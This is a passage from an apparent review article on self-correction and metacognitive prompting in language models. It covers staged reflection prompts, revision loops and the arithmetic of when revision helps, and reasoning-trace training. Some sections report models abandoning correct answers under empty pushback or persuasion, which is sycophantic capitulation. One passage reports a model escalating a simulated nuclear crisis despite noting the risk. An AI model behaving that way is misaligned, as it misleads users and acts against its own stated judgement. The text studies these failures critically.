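Elenjical and colleagues also asked volunteers at their institute to compare 580 pairs of Qwen's replies to arithmetic and answer-review questions. In each pair, one reply came from the prompt with Brown's phases and the other from a baseline, and the raters did not know which was which. Excluding ties, they judged the reply from the prompt with phases more trustworthy 84% of the time and more self-aware also 84% of the time. When the baseline was chain-of-thought, the figures were 82% for trustworthiness and 83% for self-awareness.

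These preferences are far larger than any difference in accuracy. On the two datasets that supplied the questions, Qwen's scores with the phases and with chain-of-thought prompting were less than one point apart. So the raters seem to have responded mainly to how the reasoning looked. The prompts were hidden from them, but the replies still had separate headings for planning, monitoring and evaluation, which made them look more careful. If people trust such replies more even when they are no more accurate, the format could make overreliance worse.

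The main claim is that the phases tripled the rate of successful self-correction. Raters found 24 replies with the phases in which the model made an error along the way, and judged that it then improved its answer in 12 of them (50%). For the baselines, it did so in 7 of 43 (16%). A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.005, Fisher's exact test). The true rates are still very uncertain because there were so few cases, with 95% confidence intervals of about 31% to 69% for the phases and 8% to 30% for the baselines.

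The choice of baseline matters even more. Here are the counts for each prompt:

| | Brown's cycle | Plain | Chain of thought | "Zero-shot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with an error | 24 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| Model acknowledged a possible error | 15 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Model diagnosed it correctly | 14 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Model improved its answer | 12 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Nearly half of the baseline errors come from the plain prompt, which asked for only a final number in arithmetic and so left little room for a visible correction. Without those 20 cases, the comparison is 12 of 24 against 6 of 23, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). Against chain-of-thought prompting alone, it is 12 of 24 against 3 of 12 (p ≈ 0.28). The phases may still have helped, but the data do not show a threefold gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

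With the phases, the model acknowledged a possible error in 63% of the faulty replies, only slightly more than with chain-of-thought prompting (58%). The gap was wider for correct diagnosis (58% against 33%). If a larger study confirmed this difference, it would suggest that the phases help the model identify what is wrong more than they help it notice that something is wrong. Such a study would also need to count false alarms, which these figures leave out.

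### A router that chose the wrong path

Since the phases take extra compute and are sometimes harmful, it makes sense to use them only where they help. Elenjical and colleagues tried this with a router, in which the same model labels each question "FAST" or "SLOW" before answering it. Fast questions get the plain prompt, and slow ones get Brown's phases.

For Llama, an ideal router would have sent arithmetic down the fast path, where it scored 80.7%, and answer review down the slow path. With routing, Llama scored 69.6% on arithmetic, exactly the same as with the phases alone, which suggests that the router sent every problem down the slow path. Its answer review score fell from 68.1% to 57.3% because many questions took the fast path. Routing raised Qwen's score on predicting program outputs from 55.9% to 57.9% but lowered its score on writing programs from 79.4% to 75.9%.

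Elenjical and colleagues think that the router relied on superficial features and wrongly treated short questions as easy. It also couldn't switch paths after its initial choice. They propose starting on the fast path and switching to the slow one if the model's uncertainty rises, which would at least use information from the attempt itself. The current router estimates how hard a question looks, but the choice should depend on whether the phases will improve this model's answer.

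### Rating the difficulty before solving

A more elaborate design uses several prompts, with software passing information between them. Oh (2025), in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, calls it Monitor-Generate-Verify and presents it as an implementation of Flavell's theory of metacognition. It works on an arithmetic problem as follows:

1. The model names two or three mathematical concepts that the problem needs and rates its difficulty from 0 to 1, without solving it.
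2. The model chooses a strategy from a list of about 20.
3. The model solves the problem with that strategy. The software allows 400 tokens plus up to 400 more in proportion to the difficulty, so a rating of 0.5 gives 600 tokens. It also increases the randomness of sampling for harder problems.
4. The model scores its solution from 0 to 1 on four qualities: whether the steps connect, whether the approach is reasonable, whether the calculations are correct and whether the solution answers the question.

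If the average score is at least 0.85, the process stops. Otherwise it begins again, and the model uses the low scores to reconsider the difficulty. After at most three rounds, the software returns the solution with the highest score. Unlike the single-prompt methods, this one uses monitoring to control the process, since the ratings determine how much the model may write and whether it tries again.

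With Llama-3.1-8B, the method solved 75.4% of 659 GSM8K problems. Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, solved 68.4%. Self-Verification, which generates several answers and tests each by working backwards to the facts in the problem, solved 67.1%. The new method took 9.6 seconds per problem, against 7.0 and 7.5 for the others. About 70% of problems needed only one round. Oh takes this as tentative evidence that judging a problem in advance leads to better first attempts.

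The seven-point gap on 659 problems is probably not due to chance, although Oh ran the experiment only once. But both methods used for comparison also rely on self-checking, and Oh did not test a plain or chain-of-thought prompt. Elenjical and colleagues found that the slightly older Llama-3-8B solved 80.7% of GSM8K problems with a plain prompt. The set-ups differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a single answer to a plain prompt might well have been more accurate than all three methods.

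It is also unclear which part of the procedure helped. The "strategies" are mostly names of arithmetic operations, and the list includes both "multiplication and addition" and "addition and multiplication", so choosing one can't give the model much of a plan. Replacing the difficulty ratings with random numbers would test whether the model's judgement of difficulty helped.

### Whether small models are too small to reflect

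Some researchers attribute failures like Llama's to the model's size. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. One prompt told the model to verify each step before continuing, and another asked it to criticise its reasoning and correct it if necessary. Three larger models then graded every step as correct, partly flawed or wrong.

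Both prompts lowered average reasoning quality in most cases. The effects were small, averaging about 0.15 standard deviations. Advani concludes that models of this size produce "pseudo-reflection", text that resembles reflection but invents faulty justifications, and that they fall below a capacity threshold for real reflection.

The evidence for pseudo-reflection is weaker than it looks. Calculation errors fell from 60% to 56% of flawed steps with either prompt, while the shares of made-up facts and invalid inferences rose. Advani infers that the models corrected some errors and introduced others. But because these are shares of a total, a fall in one must be offset by a rise in the others, even if the model made no new mistakes.

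Advani tested no model above the threshold and leaves finding it to future work, suggesting a search among models of 40 to 70 billion parameters or more. Liu and colleagues describe the threshold in their survey as "at least 7-9B", which readers could take to mean that 9 billion parameters are enough, but Advani claims that models of that size are too small.

*Entrospect*, by Yan, Lin and colleagues, provides some independent support. It reports that Self-Refine did not reliably improve the answers of models with 10 billion parameters or fewer, even compared with chain-of-thought prompting.

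Other results are hard to reconcile with a threshold that depends on size alone. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B are the same size, but Brown's phases lowered Llama's arithmetic score by 11 points and Qwen's by almost nothing. Training in reasoning seems a better explanation for that difference. In Wang and Zhao's experiments, Llama-2-13B gained about as much from the five stages as the far more capable GPT-4.

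The task set at each stage probably matters too. *Meta-R1* (2025) used small models to supervise reasoning models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and found that supervisors with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. These supervisors could also judge roughly how hard a mathematics problem was. Finding the flaw in a particular argument is harder, and a model that can judge difficulty may not be able to do it.

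### Confidence ratings can make a model easier to persuade

Asking for a confidence rating may do harm in a longer conversation, even though it seems the safest stage because it comes after the answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech. The models then received arguments for the wrong answers, written by GPT-4o, over up to four turns. After each turn, a separate prompt checked whether the model had changed its answer.

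Asking a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer lowered its average resistance to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, even though people who state an attitude repeatedly tend to hold it more strongly. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 19 points on average, and Qwen2.5-72B became easier to persuade under every condition. The sharpest fall was on hate speech, where Qwen2.5-7B withstood the basic arguments in 5% of cases, down from 61%.

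Llama-3.2-3B mostly became more resistant instead. So did Mistral-7B on facts and medicine, where its resistance to the basic arguments rose by 36 and 23 points respectively. Liu and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be worse at following the instruction to rate their confidence. None of the six models was a frontier model, so the effect on current frontier models could differ.

Huang and colleagues offer three possible explanations without deciding between them. Stating confidence might expose and amplify doubts that would otherwise have had no effect. The ratings might be superficial, with little connection to whatever keeps an answer stable. Or the extra task might interfere with maintaining the answer. They also found that a model's ratings usually declined over several turns before it abandoned its answer, so the ratings could serve as a warning to anyone monitoring the model,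 even though producing them weakens it.

Directly telling GPT-4o-mini to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments worked much better than reflection, raising its resistance from 60% to 95%. But every argument in this experiment supported a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all arguments would have got a perfect score. A useful test of monitoring would include good arguments and check whether the model could distinguish them from bad ones.

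### Current reasoning models

The case for staged prompts is probably weaker for reasoning models, which already write long chains of reasoning that include checks. Qwen3-8B's results fit this, since most of its scores varied little between prompts. More recent work shows that prompts still affect how larger models behave, but it is only indirect evidence about whether stages of reflection help.

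*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of short instructions on five models while keeping the question the same. The largest, the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking, changed its behaviour the most. However, one pair asked for an explanation suited to either a PhD researcher or a five-year-old. A large change in behaviour between those two instructions shows that the model adapts to its audience, but is not evidence that it detects its own mistakes.

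In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini played against one another in simulated nuclear crises. All three commented on their own reasoning, but the comments did not consistently affect their actions. Claude acknowledged that it "may be under-weighing the risks" and escalated dramatically in the same turn. GPT-5.2 assessed itself accurately, but in games without a fixed end its assessments paralysed it. A frontier model can evidently be prompted to write reflective text easily, and a staged prompt that only produces more of it may not change its behaviour much.

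### Longer output or better monitoring

Some of the benefit of a staged prompt may come just from making the model write more. Wang and Zhao's results allow a partial check because they also tested Plan-and-Solve, which tells the model to understand the problem, make a plan and carry it out, but doesn't ask for doubts or a confidence rating. On the main score for each dataset, its average gain over chain-of-thought prompting was about a third of the five-stage prompt's. So planning seems to account for part of the gain, and the reflective stages could account for at most the rest.

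The best evidence that the stages add more than computation comes from a version of the experiment in which each prompt included five worked examples. A single five-stage reply scored higher than a vote among ten chains of thought in 37 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The vote almost certainly used more computation, so extra computation can't explain the result. The worked examples might explain it, because Wang and Zhao wrote them by hand, and those for the five-stage prompt analyzed each question more fully.

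Elenjical and colleagues' results conflict with Wang and Zhao's. With Llama, prompting with Brown's phases did worse than chain-of-thought prompting on four of six tasks, so adding structure to step-by-step reasoning often hurt performance. The two studies differ in models, tasks and wording, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

To test the critical assessment stage directly, researchers could insert a preliminary answer into the model's reply, right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half, and let the model continue from there. If the model rejected wrong answers much more often than right ones, the stage would be detecting errors. Comparing these results with the same model's rejections after a neutral instruction of similar length, such as explaining the answer to a beginner, would show how much of that detection came from being told to reflect.

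## Asking a model to find and correct its own mistakes

Introspective error analysis is usually a loop. The model answers a question, criticises its answer and writes a revised one, then stops or starts another round. In intrinsic self-correction, the model uses only the question and its own earlier text.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) includes an example in which GPT-3.5 corrected its answer even though it had misidentified the mistake. In the problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 friends, and the bags cost $2 each. The model subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. When the next prompt asked it to find problems with this answer, it wrote that it had been wrong to say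 Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, although that figure came from the question and was correct. It then took three quarters of 16 and reached the right answer, $24.

### When a second look raises accuracy

Whether the loop raises accuracy depends on three numbers: the share of first answers that are right (a), the share of wrong answers that the loop repairs (r) and the share of right answers that it spoils (d). After the loop, the right answers are those that started right and stayed right, a(1 − d), plus the repaired ones, (1 − a)r. Subtracting the original a leaves:

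net gain = (1 − a)r − ad

If a self-correction loop corrects 30% of wrong answers (r) and changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones (d), a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5 points. A model that starts at 90% loses 1.5 points. The break-even starting accuracy is r/(r + d), or about 86% in this example.

Self-correction improves accuracy only if r/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, r is the fraction of wrong answers it repairs, and d is the fraction of right answers it spoils. At 50% accuracy, r only has to exceed d. At 90%, r must be more than nine times d, and at 97%, more than 32 times. A more accurate model therefore needs much more reliable criticism to avoid lowering its accuracy.

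On yes-or-no questions, a loop that reverses a random 10% of answers has r = d = 0.1, so it lowers the accuracy of any model that is right more than half the time.

### Gains that came from answer keys and weak prompts

Some early reports of successful self-correction relied on an answer key. In two methods, RCI and Reflexion, the software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. It therefore never revised a right answer, which makes d zero and a loss impossible. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this help, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

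| Model and task | First answer | With answer key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, combining facts (HotpotQA) | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

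Even with the answer key, GPT-3.5 did little better than random guessing at correcting its mistakes on the common-sense questions. It corrected about 57% of its wrong answers. Each question has five options, so guessing at random among the other four would find the right answer within two tries half the time.

Without the answer key, no model improved on any of the tasks. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, a net loss of eight answers in a sample of 200, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to correct, and the formula predicts that a correction loop is unlikely to help when so few answers are wrong.

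Other gains arose because the first prompt was poor. In one test of Self-Refine, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which were missing. In the original experiment, the share of concepts included rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to use all the concepts to the first prompt, and GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of them in a single call. Running Self-Refine on these answers took seven calls and reduced the share to 75.1%.

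*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work up to May 2024, found similar problems throughout the literature. For example, some studies of removing harmful content left the instruction to be harmless out of the first prompt. The survey found no convincing success for prompted self-correction on general tasks. It found wide agreement that models can revise well when they receive reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running their code. It identified the model's criticism of its own answers as the bottleneck.

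Weak first answers may still be inflating some results. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and found that revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 25.5 points, even though it changed 19.1% of the right answers to wrong ones. According to the net-gain formula, a gain that large is possible only if the model's first answers scored 63% or below. The slightly older Llama-3-8B solved about 81% with a plain prompt in Elenjical and colleagues' experiments, so part of Zhang's gain may come from first answers that were worse than the model could have given.

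### "Find problems" is a leading request

The feedback prompt in many of these experiments told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that this wording caused much of the damage. In their example, GPT-3.5 was asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, and correctly chose "field" over options such as "pet shops" and "tropical forest". When told to find problems with its answer, it noted that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when a more neutral prompt asked whether the response was the most appropriate one.

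Liu and colleagues compared three sets of prompts on about 3,500 questions from six datasets, always taking the model's most probable token instead of sampling. They asked the model to find problems with its answer in the first set, asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect in the second, and avoided both kinds of wording in the third.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
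|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

The neutral prompts removed the losses, so the results of Huang and colleagues depend partly on wording. But the gains are only about one percentage point or less, and the method takes three calls instead of one. On the common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00%, or one more right answer out of 1,221. The paper's title is defensible, but these results mainly show that a careful prompt does little harm.

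### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A self-correction loop can fail because the model doesn't find the mistake or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2 wrote for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and recorded the first wrong step in each. In one solution, the model dropped the word "hypochlorite" from the list at step 4. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were.

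The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five, correctly identified the step with the mistake, or the absence of one, in 52.9% of cases. Checking every step separately usually caught more mistakes but also produced more false alarms, which add up over a long solution. A model that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will flag about 40% of correct ten-step solutions.

To test whether PaLM 2 could correct its mistakes, Tyen and colleagues gave it the true location of each one. Their software deleted the faulty step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers, depending on the task. A control that restarted from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped beyond the benefit of a second try.

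Correcting mistakes could make a very accurate model less accurate, even if it were told exactly where each mistake was. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, the method corrected 44% of wrong answers but made 7% of right answers wrong, because some solutions reach a right answer despite a faulty step. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The 7% figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 45 right answers, 3 of which became wrong.

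These models are old and the tasks were artificial, but a later study, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), found that models still had difficulty locating mistakes in mathematics solutions, even when given a correct solution.

### Newer models and answers that are easy to check

The best recent evidence for self-correction comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models in seven settings, including logic, difficult reasoning, expert-level questions and word games. Revision without outside feedback improved the average score across models in every setting.

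The largest gains were on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, where the task is to find true and false values for variables that satisfy every clause of a formula. For example, setting x to false and y to true makes the clause "x or not y" false, so those values fail for any formula containing it. Finding values that work can be very hard when there are many clauses, but checking them only requires going through the clauses in turn.

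The next table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The last two columns convert the transitions that Stav and colleagues report into r and d. All figures are percentages:

| Model and task | First answer | Revised answer | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAT** | | | | |
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 50 | 6 |
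| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 73 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 68 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 57 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Multiple-choice reasoning** | | | | |
| Mistral Large | 27.8 | 26.5 | 12 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 20 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0 | 42.8 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0 | 47.8 | 27 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 85.1 | 25 | 3 |

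On SAT, the models hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one, so even Gemini 3 Pro, which started at 97%, could improve. On multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 made right answers wrong at nearly twice the rate that it corrected wrong answers. Its accuracy barely changed only because most of its first answers were wrong.

In an extreme case, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Its accuracy still rose from 11% to 13.5%, because it started with so many wrong answers that correcting a small share of them outweighed the losses. This looks more like guessing again than noticing mistakes.

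Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it is to check each of 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The ratings correlated fairly well with the average gain (0.65), but there were clear exceptions. The largest gain, 16 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, which the raters considered harder to check than most of the tasks. They rated matching brackets the easiest to check, but it gained only 3 points.

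The study's main weakness is that it has no baseline that uses the same number of model calls. Its SAT loop takes two calls, so the obvious baseline is to request two separate solutions and have a simple program check both. If Claude Haiku 4.5's attempts failed independently, at least one of the two would be right on 94% of problems, about the same as the loop achieved. The true figure would probably be lower, because real attempts tend to fail on the same hard problems.

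The revision prompt for SAT also included an instruction to check the clauses one by one, which the first prompt lacked. Adding it to the first prompt might have produced part of the gain, as a similar change did with the missing concepts.

### Whether stronger models leave harder mistakes

The formula explains why a strong model gains less even if it is just as good at repairing mistakes. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, suggests a further reason: the few mistakes that a strong model makes may be harder to repair. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then tested how well they could detect and repair their own mistakes:

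| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Model judged its answer wrong | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Repaired without a hint | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Repaired with its own hint | 27% | 15% | 13% |

A model can correct more of its wrong answers than it recognises as wrong. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers but repaired 29% when asked to check and correct them. The correction prompt probably led it to solve the problem again, which can work without identifying the mistake. The detection prompt also required a verdict before an explanation, so the model may have had to judge the solution before working through it.

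GPT-3.5's detection rate of 82% is not necessarily good, because Li tested detection only on wrong answers and didn't measure how often the model flags right answers as wrong. The study also didn't count how many right answers the loop would change to wrong ones, so it can't show whether the loop would have raised overall accuracy.

The hints were the models' own guesses about which step had gone wrong. With hints, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku made roughly half as many repairs, perhaps because wrong guesses directed them to the wrong steps. This is consistent with Tyen and colleagues' finding that giving models the true location of an error helps. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.

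The evidence that DeepSeek's mistakes were harder is weak. Its repair rate without a hint has a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35%, which overlaps widely with the other models' intervals. Li also reports that only 22% of DeepSeek's mistakes were calculation errors, against 62% of GPT-3.5's. But the models classified their own mistakes, and DeepSeek's reported shares (44%, 33% and 22%) can't come from 30 cases, though they would fit 9, 18 or 27.

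Stav and colleagues' results don't show a consistent relationship between accuracy and repair rate either. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy in both parts of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. In the multiple-choice part it repaired 25% of its wrong answers, a higher rate than three of the four weaker models. In the part without options it repaired only 9%, the lowest rate of the five. A better test would have all the models revise the same wrong solutions, so that differences in the mistakes couldn't affect the repair rates.

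### How revision spoils right answers

In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what goes wrong. They tested five non-reasoning models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,025 college-level materials science questions without images. A typical question is how strong a steel must be for use in a spring. Across the five models, the self-correction loop made 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right, a net loss of about two percentage points in accuracy.

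First answers were right about two thirds of the time, so these counts imply that the loop corrected roughly 14% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of right ones. At those rates, the loop would break even if about 58% of first answers were right. The first answers were more accurate than that, so the loop spoiled more answers than it corrected.

In 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model claimed to find a nonexistent problem and "fixed" it. Other causes, such as needless changes to rounding (9%) and new calculation errors (7%), were much less common. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it (56%). The successful corrections were spread fairly evenly over wrong formulas, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts, so the models could sometimes catch substantial mistakes.

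Accuracy fell most on easy questions (2.6 points) and least on hard ones (1.1 points). This pattern would be expected if false criticisms are common at every difficulty level, because models get more easy questions right to begin with and so have more correct answers to change. Zhang, Jia and colleagues point out that checking an answer in materials science often takes nearly as much knowledge as producing it. Having the models write and run Python code worked better, raising accuracy for four of the five models.

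Making the criticism more systematic does not necessarily help. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) forced Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, to assign each of its failed answers to one of five error types, such as looking in the wrong paragraph or making a faulty inference. The model was told which answers had failed, based on an answer key. In 96 of 100 first diagnoses, it blamed the answer's formatting. It finally got 38% of the questions right, compared with 50% when it could criticise itself in free text. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06), and Zhou had chosen the questions according to how the free-text version performed on them. Even so, the diagnoses were plainly of little use.

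### The effect of asking "Are you sure?"

Users often prompt a model to check its answer by asking "Are you sure?". The question contains no information about whether the answer is right, but a model may treat it as a sign of disapproval. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, which tested ten models on seven kinds of task using five different challenges of this kind. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%.

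The wording of the challenge strongly affected how often models changed their answers. When asked only "Are you sure?", they changed 25% of their right answers and 36% of their wrong ones. When the user said "I don't think so" first, the figures rose to 54% and 69%, and the loss of accuracy nearly tripled.

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so they were not changing answers purely at random. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6 points. Because it started at 88% accuracy, it could improve only by correcting wrong answers at more than seven times the rate at which it spoiled right ones, and changing a wrong answer doesn't always correct it.

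Recent experiments with small models show the same problem. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged the trivia answers of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models abandoned about 42% of their right answers and corrected about 13% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a challenge would raise accuracy only for a model that was right less than a quarter of the time. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges damaged right answers but did not repair wrong ones. Repeating the challenge didn't help either. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), repeating "Are you sure?" over nine turns lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 31.6% to 26.8% at its lowest point. Repeating "You are wrong" lowered it from 31.5% to 19.1%.

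Self-correction can work better when the model has room to reason before it answers again. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenged Qwen models on multiple-choice questions and varied the length of their replies. With at most 96 tokens, accuracy stayed about the same or fell by up to 2.6 points. With 1,024 tokens, it rose by 3.8 to 5.7 points. This gain may come more from the extra reasoning than from the challenge. A comparison with an equally long first answer would help settle this.

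### Choosing which answers to revise

The net-gain formula also applies to a single answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, revising it is worthwhile only when p is below r/(r + d). A model that is too accurate to benefit from revising every answer may therefore still benefit from revising its doubtful ones.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and that revision again repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. Revising all of them lowers the number of right answers by 1.5 on average. But if the model can pick out 20 doubtful answers, of which only 13 are right, revising only those answers would repair 2.1 and spoil 0.65, a net gain of about 1.5. This assumes that revision repairs and spoils doubtful answers at the same rates as the rest, which one would have to measure.

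Zhang's study of 29 models compared this kind of selective revision with never revising and always revising. Learned rules for choosing which answers to revise helped in some settings, but in others one of the two simple policies did better. Selective revision needs a confidence signal good enough to separate doubtful answers from the rest, and with a poor signal it only adds complexity.

Other methods often work better than asking a model to correct itself. If the requirements are known in advance, they belong in the first prompt. If a program can check the answer, as with Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems or code that comes with tests, the program usually takes less compute and is more reliable than the model's own criticism.

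The loop is most promising when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, but no program can check it. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of naming politicians who were born in New York. The model can check the names one at a time, and each check is easier than the original question. A question about the year of Clara Schumann's last concert can't be broken into easier checks, so a search is likely to help more than having the model review its answer.

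## Training models to check their own reasoning

A reasoning model writes a trace before answering, in which it often rechecks its work without being prompted, beginning with "wait" or "alternatively". Models learn this habit largely through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and training makes whatever led to right answers more likely. Some newer methods reward the checking itself, or a separate report on the answer.

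### How "wait" gets into a trace

One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several attempts at each problem. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

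In the gift-bag problem, GPT-3.5 counted the absent guests twice and got $18 instead of $24. During training, one attempt might make the same mistake, continue with "Wait, the 0.75 already allows for the absent guests" and finish on $24. If attempts with such corrections end in right answers more often, training makes the corrections more common. Another attempt might get $24 straight away, write "Wait, let me double-check" and repeat the same multiplication. It gets the same reward, so this kind of check also becomes more common, even though repeating the multiplication didn't help.

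When the reward depends only on the final answer, training over many problems does little to reinforce or remove a useless passage that appears equally often in right and wrong attempts. Frequent rechecking in a reasoning trace therefore shows only that training didn't remove it.

### Why it matters which mistake a check finds

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, worked out mathematically when rechecking beats starting over. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and at each step the model picks at random between a right and a wrong option. A fresh attempt succeeds about one time in a million. But if the model can identify the first wrong step after each failure and avoid it from then on, it needs at most 21 attempts, because it can make only 20 different mistakes.

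The model doesn't have to be this reliable. In their theorem, it only needs some minimum chance of finding the first wrong step once it has made the same mistake often enough. The number of attempts needed then grows polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas it can grow exponentially if the attempts are independent.

Noticing later mistakes helps much less. If the model in the 20-step example notices mistakes only in the second half, its chance of getting the first step right stays the same for the first thousand attempts. It keeps repairing the end of a solution that went wrong near the beginning. Endorsing a wrong step is harmful because it makes the model more likely to repeat it.

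Wolf and colleagues also studied real reasoning traces on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. They measured how often a model reached the right answer when it continued from different points in a trace. Some self-correction passages raised this rate sharply and others lowered it, so the word "wait" does not reliably show that a passage helps.

### Second and third solutions in the same trace

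A model often finishes a solution and then tries others before it answers. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), compared the first solution with later ones in traces from five open reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, their counts imply that later solutions corrected only 1% to 8% of wrong first ones. For each one they corrected, later solutions turned about 2 to 24 right answers wrong, depending on the model and the test.

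They conclude that the first solution is usually the best and that later ones are potentially harmful. Another of their experiments suggests the harm is much smaller. In it, they stopped each trace once repeated requests for an interim answer gave consistent results. If the counts cover all of Qwen3-8B's traces on the 2025 AIME, dropping the later solutions should raise its accuracy by about four points. Stopping early raised it from 61.1% to 61.3%, and no model's accuracy on any test changed by more than 0.2 points. The stopping rule may not cut traces exactly where the first solution ends, which could explain part of the discrepancy. Stopping early also reduced Qwen3-8B's token use on the AIME by 45%, so most of the later text seems to have wasted tokens without causing mistakes.

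The "forest" in the title is made up of trees of errors. Each tree starts with one error, the root, which leads to others, which lead to more, and a solution may contain several trees. When Jiang and colleagues corrected a later error but left its source in place, the source produced a new error within 15 steps in 84% of cases. Correcting the root instead cut the number of errors in the tree by 58%. Both results fit the theory that a check has to find the first mistake.

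They also tested how Qwen3-8B responds when a prompt inserted into its trace signals an error that it made early on. They sorted the responses into three kinds:

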